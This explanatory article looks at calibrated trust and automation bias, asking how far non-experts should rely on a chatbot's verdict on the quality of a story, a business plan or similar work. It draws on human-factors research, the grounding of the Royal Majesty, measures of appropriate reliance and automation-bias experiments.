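# Calibrated trust and automation bias: how far non-experts should rely on a chatbot's verdict on quality

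## What a chatbot's verdict is, and where the research on trust in machines comes from

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a machine can do. The term comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment in places such as cockpits, ships' bridges and control rooms. Automation bias, a term from the same field, is the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own looking and thinking. Researchers developed both ideas mainly by studying how people use instruments and control systems. People now also ask machines a different kind of question, such as whether an essay, a business plan or a theory is any good.

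A first-time writer deciding whether to pay a contest's entry fee might paste a finished short story into a chatbot and ask whether it is good enough. The chatbot rates the story 8.5 out of 10, praises the dialogue, suggests a small change to the ending and says the story is ready to submit. The writer has never edited fiction and cannot tell whether 8.5 is about right or far too high.

### How a language model produces a verdict

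A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. Developers train a very large network of adjustable numbers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of writing, correcting the numbers when the prediction is wrong. Further training, partly on people's ratings of sample answers, turns the continuations into useful replies. When the writer submits a story and a question, the model receives them as one text. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

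The model produces the score in the same way. Suppose that, when it starts the number, it assigns a probability of 60% to "8", 30% to "7" and 10% to "9". The software draws an 8, a ".5" follows, and the writer sees 8.5 with no sign that the score had a 30% chance of starting with 7. Many current models generate working before they answer, which can improve the judgement, but they still produce the final number token by token.

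A score of 8.5 also has no fixed meaning unless the request supplies a scale. A contest judge who gives a story 8.5 has usually read other entries, whereas the chatbot was given only one story. Its judgement may still be good, since its training text contains a great deal of fiction and criticism, but the user can't tell whether it is from the score alone.

A verdict is a language model's judgement of how good a piece of work is. It can be a score, a choice between two items or a critique in prose. A score is easy to act on, because the writer can set a threshold and pay the fee if the score is above it. To get a choice, the writer would paste in two versions of the opening and ask which is stronger, though both may be poor. A prose critique makes particular claims, and the writer can check some of them against the page, such as a claim that a character's name changes halfway through. Claims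 that the voice is assured or the pacing uneven can't be checked in this way. The reply in the example mixes these forms, and "ready to submit" goes further than any of them, because it depends on the other entries and the judges' taste, and the model had no information about either.

The writer has a raw verdict, meaning the model's first answer, unchecked and uncorrected. Software developers also use models as judges, often to grade thousands of texts at a time, but they seldom use raw verdicts. They may repeat the question, swap the order of the items or correct the scores against human judgements, steps that a person using a chatbot usually doesn't take.

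That gives a usable definition of a non-expert: someone who could not reliably judge the work without help and who does not process the model's output before using it. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the work, so a novelist is a non-expert about a business plan, and an accountant may be one about a sonnet. Someone who cannot judge fiction but has tested a chatbot's scores against a few hundred professionally judged stories would fall outside the definition, because they would have learned something about the scores that the first-time writer does not know.

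### How often people ask

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), but no one seems to have published a count of how many ask it for a verdict. The nearest figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to sort a large sample of consumer messages by topic. Writing made up 28.1% of messages, and its largest subcategory, "edit or critique provided text", made up 10.6% of all messages.

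That label mostly covers editing. OpenAI's instructions for the classifier define it as "Improving or modifying text provided by the user", and the sample requests are like "shorten this paragraph" or "proofread my article", with none for a judgment of whether the text is good. Requests for a verdict are therefore an unknown share of the 10.6%, and some are probably counted under other labels, since a question about a business plan could easily be classified as a request for advice.

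OpenAI released newer data in October 2026, based on a million consumer requests a month. Rijo (2026) examined the files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. The files divide requests into only seven broad topics, so they have no updated figure for editing and critique. If editing and critique still make up the same share of writing requests, they would now be around 8% of all requests, but this is a guess.

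People have also been bringing ChatGPT more questions of judgement at work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of work-related requests in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and that the share asking for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. Both figures exclude company accounts. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* by HEPI (2026), a British higher-education think tank, 94% of the 1,054 UK undergraduates surveyed said they use generative AI to help with assessed work, though help can mean many things besides feedback. David Deming, one of the economists behind the 2025 study, told Harvard (2025) that "there's very low friction in just asking it for advice or feedback".

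It is harder to tell whether people then check the answer. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that adults in the United States shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. In conversations about politics, users asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. These figures are at most weak evidence of what the short-story writer would do, because they don't cover judgements of quality and because people can check a claim without typing anything into the chat.

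### Where the research on trust comes from

Interest in people and computers as working partners goes back to the 1960s. By 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan was arguing that trust might affect how people deal with automation, just as it affects how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir took this further in a 1987 paper on decision aids, which are machines that advise a person who then decides. Muir asked how to match a user's trust to the machine's trustworthiness.

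*Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (Ingram, 2023) summarises four recommendations made by Muir. The first is to make the machine's decisions easier to interpret and train users to see how trustworthy it is. The second is to correct users' expectations by showing them how reliable the machine is and where its competence ends. The third is to give the human clear authority over decisions about the task. The fourth is to find the particular mistaken beliefs that lead users to trust the machine too much or too little, and address those in training. These steps require an employer who trains operators, or a designer who has measured where the machine fails. The short-story writer has no employer to provide training, and the chatbot's developer has probably never measured how well its scores predict the results of this contest.

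People have trusted automation both too little and too much. In a 1988 book, Shoshana Zuboff described paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers. Lee and See use the mills as their example of too little trust in *Trust in automation*, the 2004 review that much later work builds on. The mills lost some of the benefit of the machines as a result. Their examples of too much trust are the pilots who failed to take over as an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the cruise ship Royal Majesty.

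The Royal Majesty ran aground in June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and described what happened in a letter to the ship's owner, *Safety Recommendation* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to handle the change, so it kept steering by the estimate while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours, but it lasted more than 30. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) place the departure at about midday on 9 June, and Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* gives the time of the grounding as about 22:25, which was on the following evening.

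The officers had several chances to notice. At about 19:00 on the second day, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles to the west. He later explained that he did not confirm it by eye because the console display showed he had no need to. On the next watch, the second officer did not see the following buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light and finally blue and white water ahead, and he acknowledged the reports without acting on them. He never checked the ship's second positioning system, Loran-C, which he knew was accurate in the area. Nobody was hurt when the ship ran aground off Nantucket, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

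The investigators listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in their statement of probable cause. They also blamed the training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. No one on the bridge, except possibly the navigator, appeared fully proficient with the equipment, and the officers knew too little about the dead-reckoning mode. Still, they had a chart, a lookout and a second instrument, any of which could have exposed the error within minutes. The writer has no second instrument for measuring a short story's true quality, and experienced readers often disagree about it.

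In the year of the Board's letter, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures the names they still carry. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or can bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and they trace it commonly to false alarms. The mechanism is arithmetical. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 51 times, and 50 of those will be false. Operators who learn to ignore such an alarm are responding sensibly to what they have seen, and they will miss the real fault. (The pair also describe abuse, where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the result.)

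For the writer, misuse would mean paying the fee for a weak story because of the 8.5. Disuse would mean dismissing the whole reply as flattery, including a correct remark that the ending is rushed. The contest result can't show which of these happened, because a story can lose after a sound verdict, as most entries to any contest do, or win after a poorly founded one.

### Applying the account to a chatbot

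In theory, the account also applies to chatbots. Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", and turning a story into a score transforms information. Ingram describes a scheme that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which grades automation by whether it collects information, analyses it, recommends a decision or carries the decision out. The 8.5 is analysis, and "ready to submit" is a recommendation. The writer is the one who pays, and is therefore using a decision aid, the kind of machine Muir wrote about.

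The evidence applies less well to chatbots. Early studies drew on aviation and the military, where the machines were in use, and Ingram cites a warning from Pak and colleagues that many participants would have been highly trained or highly educated people from a particular working culture. Later work has used broader groups, but mostly with machines such as baggage scanners, diagnostic aids and self-driving cars, whose errors someone can usually establish. None of the founding cases involves a chatbot judging quality.

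So the question has two parts: what this account recommends to a person holding a raw verdict, and which of its assumptions a chatbot breaks. Advice to match trust to capability is easy to give for any machine, but a person can follow it only under certain conditions:

- The machine's capability at the task stays stable for long enough that experience with it yesterday is a guide to today.
- The person can observe cues, such as a status light or a record of past errors, that rise and fall with that capability.
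- The output does not depend on what the user would like it to be, just as a GPS receiver computes the same position whatever the crew hopes for.
- The person finds out when the output was wrong, and finds out soon enough to adjust.

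## What it means for trust to be calibrated

The advice to match trust to capability doesn't specify what trust is, what counts as a match, or what a person should do once the two match. The standard answers come from Lee and See's 2004 review. The experiments behind them mostly used simulated control rooms or questions with known answers, not verdicts on quality.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

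Lee and See collected definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky act itself. They define it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. A short-story writer who already knew the contest result, or who had nothing to lose by entering, would have no need to trust the chatbot's score of 8.5.

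They separate the different senses using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Information and experience shape a person's beliefs. An attitude is an emotional evaluation of those beliefs. It inclines the person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The writer may believe that the chatbot's remarks about the dialogue were perceptive, feel confident that its score will help with the decision (trust), plan to enter the contest, and finally pay the fee (reliance). Any step may fail to lead to the next. For example, a writer who trusts the score completely may still not enter because the deadline has passed.

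Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller but don't use it, because they have no time to switch it on or find the set-up more trouble than it is worth. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

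Studies have also found a gap between people's attitudes toward a system and their use of its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation. A survey in which people said they distrust chatbots would therefore be poor evidence that they ignore a chatbot's verdicts.

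### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine (functional specificity) or to its capability at a particular time and in a particular situation (temporal specificity).

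An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a language-model judge answers yes-or-no questions about manuscripts: whether the grammar is sound, whether the structure works and whether the book has a market. Its answers match the experts' 95% of the time on grammar, 75% on structure and 55% on market prospects. If the experts say yes to half of the manuscripts, a coin flip would match their answers 50% of the time, so the market verdicts are nearly worthless. Three users each have an estimate of how often the judge is right.

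| | Grammar | Structure | Market prospects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with experts | 95% | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| User A's trust | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| User B's trust | 78% | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| User C's trust | 75% | 55% | 35% | 55% |

User A's trust is right on average but wrong for two of the three functions. A will recheck grammar that needed little checking and give far too much weight to the judge's market verdicts. A's trust has no functional specificity, because A uses one figure for all three functions. User B ranks the functions correctly, but B's trust varies by only 6 points while the judge's capability varies by 40. Because of this poor resolution, B will behave much like A in practice. User C's trust is exactly 20 points too low for every function, so its resolution is perfect. C knows which verdict to take most seriously but will still reject too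 many verdicts.

A and B look good on average only because the average gives the three functions equal weight. A novelist deciding whether to give up a salary to finish the book is asking about the market, and the judge is right about that 55% of the time.

Under the right conditions, people can develop functional specificity, meaning they trust different parts of a system to different degrees. Lee and See report that in simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. They add that specificity depends on the information operators have and on their goals. A chatbot user gets comments on grammar, structure and sales in the same reply and the same tone, with nothing to show where the chatbot is less competent.

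Designers can make the same mistake as user A. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness as two numbers between 0 and 1, and intervenes when the gap between them passes a threshold. They ran it on hiring, financial and legal tasks. Among other faults, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score rather than from evidence about the task at hand.

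The Royal Majesty's officers' trust lacked temporal specificity, because they kept trusting the display as before after the receiver had switched to dead reckoning. Changes in a chatbot's reliability are at least as easy to miss. A company can put a new model behind the same chat window, and a chatbot that judges the structure of a 3,000-word story well may do badly on a novel. Trust based only on the long-run record will be wrong in both situations.

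Statistical calibration, which is distinct from calibrated trust, compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. If a model attaches a confidence of 80% to each of 100 verdicts and 80 of them turn out to be correct, the model is statistically well calibrated. Calibrated trust also depends on the user. Someone who treats those verdicts as certain trusts the model too much, even though it is well calibrated. Trust in an overconfident model can still be well calibrated if the user has learned to discount its verdicts. Statistical calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a model could achieve it by giving a confidence of 50% on every yes-or-no question and being right half the time. It also doesn't apply to the writer's 8.5, which isn't a probability.

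### What trust rests on

According to the critical review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), researchers mostly cite Lee and See for the distinctions above. Lee and See's account of where trust comes from gets less attention, but it matters at least as much to someone using a chatbot.

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds of trust between people in a widely used theory. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that ability carries over reasonably well to software but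 that integrity and benevolence fit it poorly. Lee and See had already conceded that automation has no intentions, but maintained that it embodies those of its designers.

A writer who asks a chatbot to score a story can observe a little of its performance, process and purpose. On performance, the writer sees the replies but not how often such replies are right. Correctly pointing out that a character's name has changed is evidence of ability, but judging a story's chances is a different task, and the chatbot's success rate at it may be very different. On process, the writer can learn in general terms how a language model produces a score, and can read the reasons in the reply, but can't see which features of the story made an 8 more likely than a 7. Purpose is easier to find out about because companies describe their products, but they probably describe a general assistant, which leaves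 it unclear whether anyone designed or tested the model for scoring fiction.

People may initially base their trust on a system's purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators trusted automation highly from the start because they had read a description of its purpose. A new chatbot user who has seen the company's announcements is in a similar position. Most studies can't show whether trust was based on performance, process or purpose. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers and found that many of the questionnaires had separate items for each basis, but that few researchers analysed them separately. Two papers that did so suggested that the same intervention could affect the three differently.

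Information can also feed into trust through analytic, analogical and affective processes. In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence, for example by estimating how often the machine is right and what they would gain or lose by relying on it. In the analogical process, the person puts the machine in a familiar category or goes by rules and reputation. Lee and See describe a study of warnings in which false alarms tended to slow people's responses, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. In the affective process, trust comes from feeling. Lee and See consider this process the most influential, because emotion affects a person's analysis more than analysis affects their emotion. They support this partly with a gambling experiment. Before people could recognise which choices were risky, their skin reacted when they were about to make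 one, and they began to avoid those choices.

To judge the chatbot analytically, the writer would need something like fifty stories with both a chatbot score and a known result. Without them, the writer has only analogy (the reply reads like an editor's letter, and editors know about fiction) and feeling (the reply praised the dialogue). Either could produce the right level of trust, but only by luck. Lee and See were already urging caution about machines that converse.

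### From matched trust to a decision

Even when a writer's trust matches the chatbot's capability, whether to follow its verdict also depends on how accurate the writer would be alone. Suppose a writer and an editor both correctly believe that a chatbot is right about structure 75% of the time, and each must either follow it on every manuscript or ignore it on every manuscript. If the writer would be right 60% of the time alone, they should follow it, but an editor who would be right 90% of the time should ignore it.

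In practice, people's behaviour depends on how accurate they believe they are. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to control a system by hand, while those with low self-confidence are more inclined to leave it to the automation. Self-confidence can be very inaccurate. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour, which performed exactly as well as they did. Correcting people's self-assessments doesn't always help. *Knowing about knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial designed to do this. The tutorial made reliance more appropriate among people who had overestimated their ability, but could make it less appropriate among those who had underestimated it.

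Whether to act on a verdict depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the verdict is to be right. Suppose a chatbot calls a business plan good, and the founder's trust is calibrated at 75%, the rate at which such verdicts are right. If the founder would lose $40,000 on a bad plan and make $10,000 on a good one, acting on the verdict has an expected value of 0.75 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $40,000, a loss of $2,500. If the two amounts were swapped, acting on it would have an expected gain of $27,500. In general, if a wrong verdict would cost L and a right one would bring in G, acting pays on average only when the verdict's chance of being right is above L/(L + G). That threshold is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the same calibrated trust favors acting only in the second.

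### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Because reliance is an act, researchers can observe whether people rely on a machine in the right cases. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of this. A participant makes a decision alone, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final decision. The measures use only the cases where the participant's first decision differs from the advice, because when they match, researchers can't tell whose judgement the participant relied on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed took this approach.

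- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person was wrong and the machine was right, and asks in what share of them the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person was right and the machine was wrong, and asks in what share of them the person held firm.

To see how the measures work, suppose people sort 100 manuscripts into publishable and unpublishable. Working alone, each person gets 60 right and the machine gets 75. Both are right about 45 and wrong about 10. Only the machine is right about 30, and only the person is right about the other 15. People keep their answer whenever the machine agrees with it.

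| What the person does | Switched when only the machine was right | Held firm when only the person was right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 75 |
| Never follows the machine | 0 of 30 (0%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 60 |
| Switches at random in two-thirds of disagreements | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 70 |
| Has some ability to spot bad advice | 15 of 30 (50%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 72 |
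| Switches readily but catches most bad advice | 24 of 30 (80%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 78 |

The person with some ability to spot bad advice would still have done better by following the machine every time. Only the person in the last row beats both the machine and an unaided human, which Schemmer and colleagues require before they call reliance appropriate. They cite earlier work in which always relying on the machine is appropriate because it is right 99% of the time and a human only 50%. Yet a person who did so would fail their test, because scoring 99% only matches the machine.

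They attribute part of the difference to the kind of error a machine makes. If its errors are random, no one can spot them, and the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the machine. Judging case by case helps only if the errors are systematic, so that a person can learn to recognise them. Even then, a non-expert may be unable to do so.

Adding the two percentages gives a simple test of whether people can tell good advice from bad. When there are only two possible answers, the percentages add up to 100% for someone who switches equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, like the random switcher in the table. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, participants switched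 to correct advice 29.59% of the time and held firm against wrong advice 71.87% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem mainly to have been reluctant to change their minds.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time and to wrong advice 30.55% of the time, which is some sign that they could tell the two apart, though the improvement was only borderline significant. Average trust was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so measuring only trust would have missed the change.

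Other experiments show why both measures are necessary. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, with no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier studies that people often can't tell the two apart, even with explanations.

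The short-story writer would be hard to score on either measure, because both require a correct answer and a judgement the person made before seeing the advice. A writer who had no opinion of the story's chances before reading the 8.5 had no initial answer to keep or change.

### Disagreement over the definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what calibrated trust means. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found the terms appropriate trust, calibrated trust, warranted trust, justified trust and several others, often with more than one definition each. Some papers define appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. Another defines it as the fraction of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right or did not follow it when it was wrong, which measures reliance. A third definition requires the person to have justified beliefs about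 the other party's dispositions.

Mehrotra and colleagues try to distinguish the terms used for trust by whether each concerns beliefs, intentions or actions. In their example, a driver named Mary doubts her GPS, which is in fact reliable, but plans to use it in an unfamiliar area. Her trust is not appropriate, because her belief is too pessimistic, but they call it well placed, because her intention suits the device. If she then recognises a landmark and switches the GPS off because she thinks it is poor, her action is unjustified. A single label such as "calibrated" would not capture these differences.

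They also distinguish appropriate trust from warranted trust. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a website because of its polished design may happen to trust it the right amount, but that trust is unwarranted. The same would be true of a writer who trusted a chatbot's judgement because the chatbot wrote well, even if its judgement turned out to be good. Wischnewski and colleagues, by contrast, treat calibrated and warranted trust as more or less the same.

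Wischnewski and colleagues found that most studies of calibration compare people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and count trust as calibrated if the more reliable system gets the higher rating. Suppose people rate their trust in a system that is right 90% of the time at 6 out of 7, and their trust in one that is right 60% of the time at 5. They have ranked the systems correctly, but they may still trust the weaker one far too much. In Lee and See's terms, this comparison is closer to a test of resolution than of calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that much research still records trust as a single overall rating, which could not reveal user A's mistake about grammar and market prospects.

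Definitions of appropriate reliance also vary. Suppose a person and a machine are both wrong, and the person doesn't change their answer. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves it out. A less common approach, based on whether the technology's influence is good or bad, classifies it as detrimental reliance. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

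Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that trust calibration makes sense for well-defined problems but that researchers have stretched it to cover decisions that don't meet its assumptions. Calibration assumes that someone can say whether the machine's output was correct, that the standard for judging the machine stays the same, and that the person's goals and options are already fixed. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI system for help at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. The system correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the system's measurement, but the choice of path also depended on shelter and footing.

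Some verdicts on quality fit these assumptions better than others. Questions of grammar usually have a correct answer. For structure, the nearest substitute is agreement among experts, so the invented example used that to measure capability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may also lack a single correct answer. The standard can also shift during use, because writers who learn from a chatbot what good fiction is like may end up judging the chatbot by the standards it taught them. Even if the chatbot is correct that the story is good, the writer would still have to work out whether it suits this contest and whether to spend another month revising it first.

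## Automation bias: following the machine instead of checking

People can have a fair idea of how reliable a machine is and still stop checking its work. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this habit automation bias in the 1990s. The older evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, and the newer evidence from people solving puzzles and answering trivia questions with a chatbot available. All of these tasks had correct answers, but there may be no correct answer to how good a short story is.

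### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't detect it. A commission error is following an aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it.

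Suppose that in the second scene of the short-story writer's draft, the narrator quotes a letter that doesn't arrive until the fourth, and the chatbot doesn't mention it. The writer would normally reread for continuity, but skips this check because the chatbot found only one small fault. The uncaught mistake is an omission error. Now suppose the chatbot recommends cutting the last paragraph because the ending is already clear. The writer cuts it, removing the only sentence that explains who sent the letter. Following this advice is a commission error, because rereading the story would have exposed the problem.

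Complacency means monitoring or checking a machine too little while assuming that it works. The term describes a person's behavior, whether or not anything goes wrong. A writer who accepts ten suggestions without rereading the story has been complacent even if all ten were good.

A missed flaw is an omission error only if the writer could have spotted it alone. Otherwise, the chatbot's failure to mention it made no difference. To show that an aid caused people to miss something, we need to know what they would have noticed without it.

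### An aid that was right 94% of the time

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in full. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

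Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It gave no message for six of the events and a wrong instruction for another six, so it was 94% reliable in each respect. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in either way and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
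|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. Both groups faced the same events on the same display, so having the aid must have made people less watchful. The aided students also made an average of 3.92 of the six possible commission errors. Only one made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

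The aided students still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events the aid handled properly than the unaided group did, and to about 6 fewer of the other 12. A student who looked only at the aid's messages and obeyed every one would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67, so also having instruments that were never wrong gained them less than one correct response. Their joystick control was no better than the unaided group's, so they don't seem to have put the attention they saved into flying.

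Afterwards, the aided students estimated, on average, that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions had been correct. Both figures were actually 94%. If these estimates reflect trust, the students trusted the aid too little even though they relied on it too much. Telling them the true figure would have made their trust better calibrated but, if anything, given them less reason to check the gauges.

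Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. But errors were more closely related to whether students felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map, a feeling that correlated 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. The researchers asked about it after the flights, so some students may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

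A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding another crew member, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. The standing notice in many chat windows that the chatbot can make mistakes is probably closest to the "Verify" prompt.

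### Three ways to accept a wrong answer

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by giving students written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

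On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but most chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had gone wrong because they didn't check the gauges. The choice was easier in the scenarios than it would be in a real flight, because the scenarios showed students both sources and stated how reliable each was.

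Later experiments recorded what people looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify it and order the right repair. Most readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the software could log which ones each student opened and for how long.

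In the first experiment, 14 of the 56 students worked alone and 42 had an aid that diagnosed the faults. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 aided students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked alone identified the same fault correctly. Some versions of the aid also recommended repairs or carried them out, but this had no significant effect on how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

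Of the 18 students who missed the error, seven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right.

For the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the students had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, and Manzey and colleagues sorted them by three mechanisms:

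- **Not checking.** Six students had not opened all the necessary readings.
- **Looking without taking it in.** Four had opened every reading but could not correctly report what it showed. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
- **Discounting contrary evidence.** One student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could give no clear reason.

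Eleven people are too few to show how common each mechanism is. The questions also came after the decision, so a student might have noticed the low flow and later remembered it as normal because the aid's diagnosis implied it was. The viewing times from the first experiment make this less likely, since the students who missed the error there never slowed down.

A writer could make all of these mistakes. After reading a chatbot's comment that the ending is clear, the writer might not look at it again (not checking) or might ignore a friend who found it confusing (discounting). The writer might also reread the ending with that comment in mind and find it clear (looking without taking it in). This last mistake is hard to catch because the writer thinks they have checked. It is also harder to show that someone has made this mistake with a story than with a gas flow, because the ending may in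 fact be clear.

### Whether expertise or practice protects

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts as well as novices show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not get rid of complacency. They attributed both problems largely to attention, and found complacency mainly when people had several tasks to do at once.

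Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that tested how pilots responded to ice forming on an aircraft. Decision aids helped the pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, the pilots did worse than they would have with no aid, mainly because they followed the aids' recommendations even when these were contradicted by the feel of the aircraft, which the pilots had the skill to interpret.

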